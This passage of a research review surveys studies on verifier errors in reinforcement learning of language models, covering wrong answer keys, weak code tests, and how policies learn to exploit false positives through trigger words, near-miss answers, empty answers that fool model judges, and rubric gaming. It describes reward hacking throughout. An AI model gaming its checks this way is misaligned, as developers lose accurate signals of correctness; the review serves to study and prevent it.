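Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. There is little other evidence on verifier errors from models this large.

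### Why other studies found more tolerance

Zhu and Kang point out that Lv and colleagues' finding that training can tolerate 40% flipped rewards concerned random errors. Other apparent disagreements involve answer keys that were actually wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered answer keys by adding or subtracting small numbers and changing signs. Results were still good with 60% of the keys wrong, but with 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct key. A policy would seldom produce the exact wrong answer in a randomly altered key, so many of these keys probably gave no reward.

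Wrong answer keys waste training problems even when the policy cannot match them. In a training set of 800 problems, Yang and colleagues replaced some keys with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of keys replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. The policy would have received almost no rewards for wrong answers in these runs, so the smaller gains with more keys replaced probably reflect the loss of usable problems.

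Entirely random keys did more damage than that account predicts. When Zhu and Kang used keys such as random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This may be because accidental matches were the only source of reward. A single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87, and the training set had no correct keys to offset it. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

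*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their conclusion because it also took its wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, using its most frequent wrong answer to each problem. With up to 30% of keys wrong, most results across seven combinations of model and subject stayed close to those of the clean run. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, while Llama learned the wrong keys almost as fast as the correct ones. These results and the small loss Zhu and Kang found at 10% suggest that a modest share of wrong keys often does little harm, and that the harm depends on the model.

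### Weak tests compared with stricter ones

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports the most careful experiment on weak tests. Zhang preregistered the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data. The experiment compared two ways of rewarding programs for the same 250 MBPP tasks. One used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task.

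The two arms were otherwise identical. Each used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and was run five times for 400 steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang also used the extra tests to score the trained models on 292 tasks not used in training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, another set of programming problems.

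The Qwen model's training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The one-sided 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The bounds for the other two models were also below 1.5 points on the full set of held-out tasks, but Llama's was not on the MBPP tasks alone.

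The 0.75-point bound is large relative to the improvement from training. Both arms improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. The weak tests could therefore have reduced the improvement by about a third without exceeding the bound, though the best estimate is about a tenth.

The verifier in the stricter arm also made mistakes. Among programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang could confirm only about half as wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). On one task, 48 of the 102 extra tests require the output of a faulty reference solution, so a correct program can never earn a reward in that arm. The experiment therefore compares two flawed verifiers, and false negatives in the stricter arm may have offset some of the harm from false positives in the other.

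### Predicting where wrong programs will pass

Before training, Zhang had each model write 16 programs per task. Of the programs that passed the original tests, Zhang calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted which tasks would have more false positives during training, meaning programs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80, and adjusting for task difficulty hardly changed it. These false positives include correct programs that the extra tests rejected by mistake.

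| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on tasks the audit flagged | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong programs | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all false positives came from 18 tasks, so repairing a few test suites could eliminate many of them. However, programs written during training exposed weak tests on 74 tasks where the audit's 16 samples had shown none. Llama's figure of 62.78% is the least certain in the table because Zhang audited its programs least thoroughly.

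### Did training make the mistakes more common?

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. False positives made up about 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent error patterns. For 9 of them, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among passing programs before training as after it. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single wrong program.

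The way GRPO assigns advantages explains part of this. When correct and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong ones. The update rewards only wrong programs when no correct program in the group passes. Depending on the model, this happened in 11.9% to 13.9% of groups with at least one passing program.

Training on groups that reward only false positives can reinforce mistakes, so the share of such groups might have grown in a longer run. Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no increase. The result is fairly strong for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

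Even if wrong programs remain a constant share of passes, their number can grow along with that of correct ones as the policy passes more often. In Llama's longer runs, one estimate showed false positives rising as a share of all programs, mostly early on, while another was consistent with no change. The evidence is stronger against a rapid shift towards wrong programs than against slow reinforcement of them.

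Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and runs of this length. The longer runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they provide no evidence about larger models or longer programs, where a policy may have more opportunities to exploit weak tests.

### Do errors cluster within a group?

If errors repeat on a task, they should cluster among the answers in a rollout group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, as mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), a group of eight carries as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent answers.

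The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This fits the idea that answers to one problem tend to share a form that the checker handles badly. But Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty could also produce the correlation, because hard problems would have more errors than easy ones in every group.

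Problem difficulty can explain more or less of the correlation between errors on the same problem, depending on what counts as an error. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers at random, and the policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Wrongful rejections can then occur only on the solved half, but this produces a correlation of only about 0.05. A correlation of 0.53 would require error rates that differ much more between problems.

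Xin calculated the 0.53 correlation from the checkers' verdicts against the answer keys, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study. Xin does not explain how the calculation separated wrongful rejections from deserved ones. If it counted deserved rejections as errors, the correlation would mostly reflect which problems the model could solve. Until someone repeats the measurement with independent labels, it is weak evidence about how strongly verifier errors cluster.

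Xin did not train a policy, so the effect of such clusters on learning is also unknown. Plesner and colleagues found little harm from flipping a whole group's verdicts, but they drew new flips each time, so they did not test what happens when the same groups of errors recur throughout training.

### Why wrong keys did damage and weak tests did little

Gupta and Joshi classify the errors in both results as ones the policy cannot exploit, and say such errors behave much like noise. This classification does not explain why Zhu and Kang found losses of up to 10 points and Zhang found almost none. No experiment has compared wrong answer keys with weak tests on the same tasks, so the explanations below are inferences.

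The most likely reason is that a wrong answer key rewards the policy only for wrong answers, while a correct program usually still passes weak tests. Training with weak tests also still pushes the policy away from programs that fail even the simple tests.

The amount of error also differed. Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from keys that were all wrong. In Zhang's Qwen runs, about 15% of rewarded programs were false positives, and about half of those (roughly 7% of rewarded programs) were confirmed as wrong. With 10% of keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's loss was 1.5 points, and Zhang estimates that the MBPP experiment could not reliably detect true gaps of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. Zhang's models also gained only about 2 points from training, so there was little gain for errors to reduce.

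A separate team's study of larger coding agents supports the first explanation. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real Python projects. They used language models to find suspect tests and confirmed each error by running code. In their sample of the original tasks, a test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

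They then trained the model on sets of 512 tasks matched for difficulty, with three runs per set. Replacing most of the tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, and repairing a few, raised accuracy by 2.4 points on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the previously passing wrong patches made no detectable difference. The policies trained with and without the added tests produced about the same number of patches that those tests catch. Most false positives remained in both sets, so Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing them all.

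Two studies of competitive programming suggest that weak tests can matter more. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with either original or newly generated tests and found that the run with new tests improved more steadily on medium and hard problems. The two runs used separately filtered sets of 3,000 problems, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems with weak tests to its training data in one experiment, and problems with unverified or faulty tests in another. It reports that both kinds of error can make a policy settle early on a poor strategy or cause training to collapse. This is weaker evidence of cause than Zhang's comparison on identical tasks, because adding problems changes more than the error rate. But many wrong programs for competition problems share a shortcut, such as ignoring rare edge cases, and a policy could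 learn it on one weakly tested problem and use it on others.

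## When the policy learns to produce wrong answers that pass

False positives do the most damage when the policy can learn to produce them, because the FPR then rises during training and the J measured at the start no longer applies. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer to a task and also accepts one particular wrong answer. If that answer makes up 4% of the policy's wrong answers, the FPR is 4% and J is 0.96. If training raises that share to 97%, J falls to 0.03.

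The sign of J is a safe guide when the verifier's errors are random, but not when they are systematic. A verifier that never rejects a right answer has a J of 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative, but a policy trained on it can still get worse if the same wrong answers pass every time.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a policy learns to produce wrong answers that pass. They divide answers into those that are right, those that are wrong but accepted, and those that are rejected. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, so false negatives cannot cause a loss of accuracy. They also treat training as smooth movement along the exact gradient of the average reward, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty.

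Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. The share of right answers is then A(1 − h), and it changes at the rate

(1 − h) × (rate of change of A) − A × (rate of change of h)

Average reward, which equals A, never falls, because training follows its gradient. By Proposition 3.1, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some moment in training. Accuracy can therefore improve while precision falls, as long as acceptance rises fast enough. For example, suppose A rises from 60% to 70%. If h rises from 20% to 25%, the share of right answers still grows, from 48% to 52.5%. If h instead rises to 35%, the share of right answers falls to 45.5%.

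Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for h to grow. Each group of answers has an average score, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The share of accepted answers that are wrong grows if and only if

(error score − right score) · (right score − rejected score) + h × |error score − right score|² > 0

Here "error" stands for accepted wrong answers. The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree.

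Moya and colleagues call the term with h "hack bias". Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it grows with h if the scores stay the same. Errors that have become more common can therefore become even more common.

The other term is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when an update that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. For example, if right answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still, an update towards right answers makes answers longer, which favours accepted errors even more than right answers. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, h shrinks.

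Moya and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with eight prompts, 48 possible answers to each, and a policy with four parameters. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. The table shows the results for different starting conditions, with J calculated for this report from the starting shares.

| Accepted answers that are wrong | J | Leakage | Hack bias | Share of right answers during training |
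|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | −1 | 0.4 | Rises |
| 30% | 0.63 | −1 | 1.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | Falls |
| 30% | 0.63 | +1 | 1.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| 30% | 0.63 | −3 | 1.2 | Rises |

Three of these runs began with the same J, acceptance rate and precision. They ended differently because Moya and colleagues had changed the features of the rejected answers, and error rates don't measure those features.

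They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint that was right in the last pair and wrong earlier, so copying the hint earned a reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. J was about 0.44 at the start and never became negative.

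This model had already learned from examples to copy the hint, and 56% of its accepted answers were wrong before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows how quickly GRPO can spread an error that is already common, but not how a rare error becomes common. Later sections cover Moya and colleagues' proofs about detecting accepted errors and correcting for them with audits.

### A task with three possible answers

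The simplest case in the paper is a single task with one right answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. Writing A for the probability of acceptance, as before, Moya and colleagues show that

rate of change of log(error / right) = (1 − A) × (error − right)

where "error" and "right" are the probabilities of the two accepted answers. The error's share of accepted answers grows only if the error is already the more common of the two, so that h is above one half.

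Both answers earn the same reward, but the gradient raises each accepted answer's parameter in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer becomes even more common relative to the other. Moya and colleagues caution that this effect comes from how the example is parameterised and that neural networks may not all behave this way. With the natural gradient, the probabilities of both answers would grow by the same factor and h would stay constant.

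The rest of this subsection is this report's own derivation from that example. Suppose the policy starts by giving the right answer 1% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 4% of the time and the rejected answer 95% of the time, so J is 0.96. At first, both accepted answers become more common. The right answer peaks at about 3.4%, when the wrong one makes up just over half of all answers, and then declines. By the time the accepted wrong answer reaches 96%, the right one has fallen to about 1.3% and average reward has risen from 5% to 97%. If the starting shares of the two accepted answers were swapped, the right answer would become dominant instead.

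Hard tasks are vulnerable because the right answer starts out rare. If the policy gives a particular accepted wrong answer 2% of the time, training raises that answer's probability relative to the right one's on tasks the policy solves less than 2% of the time, and lowers it on tasks the policy solves more often. An h above one half is the same as a precision below 50%, which is common on hard tasks even when the verifier's FPR is low, as the first section showed.

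The effect of accepted errors also depends on whether they are alike. If each wrong answer has its own parameter, each competes with the right answer separately. A right answer with a probability of 3% would pull further ahead of twenty different wrong answers at 1% each, but fall further behind a single wrong answer at 20%. This may partly explain why weak tests did so little harm in Zhang's experiment, where the 55 confirmed wrong programs on the worst task were all different. The comparison is loose, though, because right programs vary too.

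By this reasoning, a rare error should disappear on any task that the policy can often solve. It can spread only if the tasks share a feature, so that rewarding the error on one task makes it more likely on others. Suppose the policy solves each of 1,000 tasks 30% of the time, and 0.1% of its answers to each are wrong but contain a phrase that gets them accepted. If each task has its own parameters, these answers become less common on every task. If we add one parameter that controls the phrase on all 1,000 tasks, the updates from all the tasks add up, and the phrase becomes more common if it appears in more than about 0.03% of answers.

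Right answers also share features, such as careful arithmetic, and these favour correctness in the same way. The calculation leaves them out, so it overstates how easily a phrase can spread. But a phrase is identical on every task, so it may be easier for a policy to repeat than a skill.

### Rewarding near misses and keywords

Egashira and colleagues used the decimal sums described earlier to test false positives that a policy could learn to produce. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted near misses, meaning answers whose error was less than a fixed fraction of the true result. In another, it accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives the share of new sums that each model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

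| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6%, 86.2% | 16.2%, 75.8% |
| No errors | 85.6%, 91.0% | 93.5%, 96.2% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2%, 89.2% | 87.4%, 92.8% |
| Accepts errors below 100% of the true result | 66.9%, 86.4% | 50.8%, 68.2% |
| Accepts errors below 10% of the true result | 69.2%, 87.4% | 54.3%, 70.4% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3%, 90.0% | 54.3%, 82.6% |
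| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6%, 4.0% | 2.0%, 21.2% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while accepting near misses lowered them by 16 to 43 points. Making the tolerance ten times stricter changed scores by only 2 to 4 points. With near misses accepted, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every rollout in every group received a reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

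The policies trained with "Certainly" also reached a plateau. They learned to open with that word and then mostly continued with correct working. Qwen could still solve 90.0% of the sums within 16 attempts, about as many as after clean training, but much less reliably. Some of the apparent progress in these plateaus may not be better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% in a single attempt at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

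With "python", both models collapsed. They wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution. In one example, the correct result was 79.637 and the model gave −33.054. Qwen solved 86.2% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts before training, and 4.0% afterwards.

Egashira and colleagues then cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the true result, or only below it. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and so had a higher J than the two-sided one, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided interval pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

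A likely reason is that the policy makes small errors, so it has the best chance of acceptance when it aims for the middle of the range the verifier accepts. With the wider, two-sided interval, the middle was the true result. If the verifier accepts only errors of up to 10% above the truth, an answer aimed at the truth fails whenever it comes out slightly low, and aiming 5% too high is safer, which is why the narrower interval rewarded a consistent mistake.

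### Telling a plateau from a collapse

"Certainly" and "python" both guaranteed a reward, so the difference must come from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a correct verifier. Suppose four of the eight answers in a group are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three answers contain the trigger and two of those are right, the conditional advantage is +0.33. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

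To test the measure, they collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo3-7B and looked for three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. After they removed phrases with symbols, 149 remained, of which 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 had a negative one. They trained one model for each of the 30 positive phrases and for each of a random quarter of the negative ones, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing that model's phrase. The table gives four examples.

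| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

These examples match the general pattern:

- **Positive conditional advantage:** the policy tends to reach a plateau, whether the phrase is common or rare at the start. Training towards right answers also spreads the phrase. Once it is in almost every answer, the verifier accepts everything and learning stalls.
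- **Negative and common:** the policy collapses. The model rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions over and over and gave no answer.
- **Negative and rare:** the phrase disappears and training goes almost as well as with a correct verifier.

Egashira and colleagues say that rare, negative phrases disappear because the oracle reward does not reinforce them. This explanation is incomplete, because the verifier in use rewarded every answer that contained such a phrase. The three-answer case suggests a fuller explanation. OLMo got about 16% of sums right before training, so right answers were much more common than answers with "let me verify", and their share grew faster.

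The threshold of one half does not apply exactly here, because "Reason step by" was also less common than right answers at the start, yet it took over. The shared-feature calculation would predict a lower threshold, since the phrase could earn a reward on every sum, but it can't determine where between 5.9% and 12.8% the threshold should lie.

To use conditional advantage as a forecast, a developer needs correct labels for a sample of answers and has to know or guess the trigger. Egashira and colleagues chose three-token phrases partly because single tokens gave a less consistent pattern. They trained each model once, for at most 300 steps, and 18 runs hit a time limit before that. They tested no phrases that began below 5%, so the runs do not show whether a much rarer trigger could spread over a longer run.

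### How far the pattern holds

The main results were stable across three random seeds. Two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gave similar results, although one algorithm, Dr. GRPO, showed a slight decline after a plateau on near misses. Other variations changed the outcome.

The effect of a verifier error depended partly on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so using that word as a trigger had no effect. Rewarding near misses, which had caused plateaus in the base models, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that these rewards encouraged no further improvement because the model could already give nearly correct answers.

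Triggers also differ in how easily a policy can produce them. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, the FPR usually stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. Ranges that were wider, or that were around 300 tokens, about the length answers reach in clean training, were easier to hit and led to something closer to a plateau.

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less harmful. When "python" got wrong answers accepted 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse, and Qwen's oracle reward began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training was close to ideal. The difference between 80% and 100% is large because right answers always pass. A wrong answer with the trigger therefore earns as much as a right one at 100% but less on average at 80%, so training at 80% still favors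 right answers if the policy can find them.

The effect of combined verifier errors is hard to predict from the effect of each error alone. Separately, rejecting English answers had only delayed training, and accepting answers containing "Certainly" had led to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues combined the two rules, with the language rule taking priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

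### A few corrupted rewards in the worst case

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already shown in theory that rare errors can ruin an agent's performance. Their agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two rewards differ in corrupted states. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the true rewards.

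No agent can do well in every case if the corruption is unrestricted, so Everitt and colleagues simplify the problem. They assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Some states may be known to be free of corruption, and only a few of the remaining "risky" states are corrupted. They also assume that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even under these assumptions, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, the agent would collect 0.01 per step instead of the 1 available. The proof needs only two corrupted states, which correspond to one false positive and one false negative from a verifier. The state that looks best to the agent is really worth 1/n, and a state that appears to be worth 1/n is really worth 1.

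The result also holds for an agent that tries to allow for corruption by treating observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Such an agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. A policy in RLVR is in a similar position if the verifier that wrongly accepted an answer is its only source of information about whether that answer is right.

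The theorem shows that a low error rate cannot by itself rule out failure, because an agent that maximises reward learns to reach the states where the reward is too high. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the agent eventually visits every state. A language model samples only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the theorem does not imply that a typical training run will fail.

Everitt and colleagues show that a less single-minded agent is safer. Suppose it chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a suitable threshold, and then stays there. If k of n states are corrupted, its regret per step is at most

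1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

With one state in 1,000 corrupted, this is about 0.06. The guarantee depends on there being many more states with a high true reward than corrupted states, and hard tasks often don't meet this condition. If most of the policy's accepted answers to a task are wrong, a random choice among them will usually be wrong too.

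## Exploited errors in judges, rubrics and rule checkers

Researchers planted most of the exploitable errors described so far, but in three of the four studies below, the policy exploited faults the verifier already had. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a language model judge. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a program that checks answers to logic puzzles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used judges that grade against a list of criteria. The fourth study, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), planted biases in a judge to measure how long a policy took to exploit them.

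| Verifier | Policy | Onset | Gap between training reward and oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge, mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | About step 450 on one problem set and 400 on another | Shown only as curves; on the first set, oracle reward fell steeply late in training |
| The same judge, general science (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | About step 200 | About 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
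| Logic checker (Helff and colleagues) | Olmo-3-7B | About step 250 | About 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500 |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine and science (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gradual; score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 | Shown only as curves; wrongly credited share of new credits rose to 65% and 75% |
| Rubric judge with an injected bias (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Steps 68 to 478 in six settings, never in two | At least about 0.1 at onset, by definition; at most 0.5 |

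Step counts can't be compared between rows because each team chose its own batch size and training settings. Most of the oracles are also language models, so the gaps depend on those models' judgments.

The pattern is older than RLVR. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against learned reward models and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model. Training beyond a certain point lowered the gold reward, according to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics. Gupta and Joshi say that developers using RLVR, by contrast, often treat the verifier as exact.

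### Judges that misapply their standard

Huang and colleagues checked each answer with rules first, then used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. They tested an off-the-shelf reasoning model as the judge, and the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

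The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the off-the-shelf one but led to worse training. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rules alone, 57.3% with the off-the-shelf judge and 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge. The scores after training come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the later collapse of the run with the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 steps, that judge's rewards surged while the oracle reward, based on GPT-4o's grading, fell.

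The damage was clearer on other data. On a second set of mathematics problems, the best score was 55.5% with the fine-tuned judge and 58.7% with rules alone. After training with the same judge on general science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on the GPQA benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%, while training with rules alone gave 41.4%. The policy had learned to write answers that were empty or had no real content, which model judges can be led to accept.

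Fine-tuning a judge does not always have this result. With a different fine-tuned judge, the policy reached 57.0% on the first set of problems, and Huang and colleagues found no sign of exploitation. They also tested a judge that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout a run of about 550 steps. They suggest that text in an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that skips this step is harder to mislead. The run supports this explanation but does not isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the judges also differed in size and training.

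Rubric judges can fail more gradually. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three more capable models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share, by rubric weight, all three panel models rejected.

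With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge on medical questions. Each setting had only one run.

The share of new credits that are undeserved can rise even if the judge's error rates stay constant, because fewer new credits are deserved when real progress slows. A rising share therefore does not prove that the policy was getting better at exploiting the judge. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are stronger evidence of harm. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the policy trained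 with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It gave credit for multi-part criteria when the answer met only some of the parts, treated unstated points as stated, and accepted related content in place of the specific claim required. The proportions hardly changed during training. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The trained model seems to have drifted towards answers that judges tend to overrate, rather than learned a single trick.

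The earlier table understates this weak judge's FPR and FNR. The 10.3% and 6.8% it gives for medical questions are shares of all criteria, not of unmet and met criteria respectively, since they add up to 100% with the 82.9% on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel. The science figures also add up to 100% with the agreement rate.

A judge can also become so easy to satisfy that it stops providing a learning signal. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a rubric judge that could award high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. At one checkpoint, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric provided no learning signal for those groups.

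### Standards that reward the wrong thing

A verifier can apply its standard correctly and still reward bad answers if the standard leaves out something the designer wanted. A more accurate verifier does not solve this problem.

The logic checker is an example. In each task, the model receives descriptions of trains going east or west and has to find a rule that explains the difference. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether an answer gives the right direction for each train, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

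Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames the trains and cars before testing the answer. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names does not. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one against each checker, for about 500 steps. For the copy trained against the original checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original checker's reward then kept rising while the renaming checker's reward levelled off. For the copy trained against the renaming checker, the gap between the two rewards stayed near zero throughout.

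The two runs differed only in the checker, so they are good evidence that the weaker checker caused the shortcut, though there was only one run of each kind. The renaming checker is also imperfect, because an answer that described each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and loads would still pass after the names changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in rubrics even when the judge was strong. They trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and the reference panel then compared the policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

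On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's on completeness, but 0.85 points lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The panel may have preferred the untrained model partly because it liked shorter answers, but that is less likely to explain the drop in factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check accuracy or penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became longer and contained more false claims.

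This imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline in quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights. A better judge reduced the decline. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one.

Comparing a judge with a better judge that uses the same rubric reveals where the first judge misapplied the rubric. Finding faults in the rubric itself requires someone to assess the answers by other means.

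### What decides whether a policy finds an error

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which error a policy will exploit first with a measure they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the trigger × FPR for those answers

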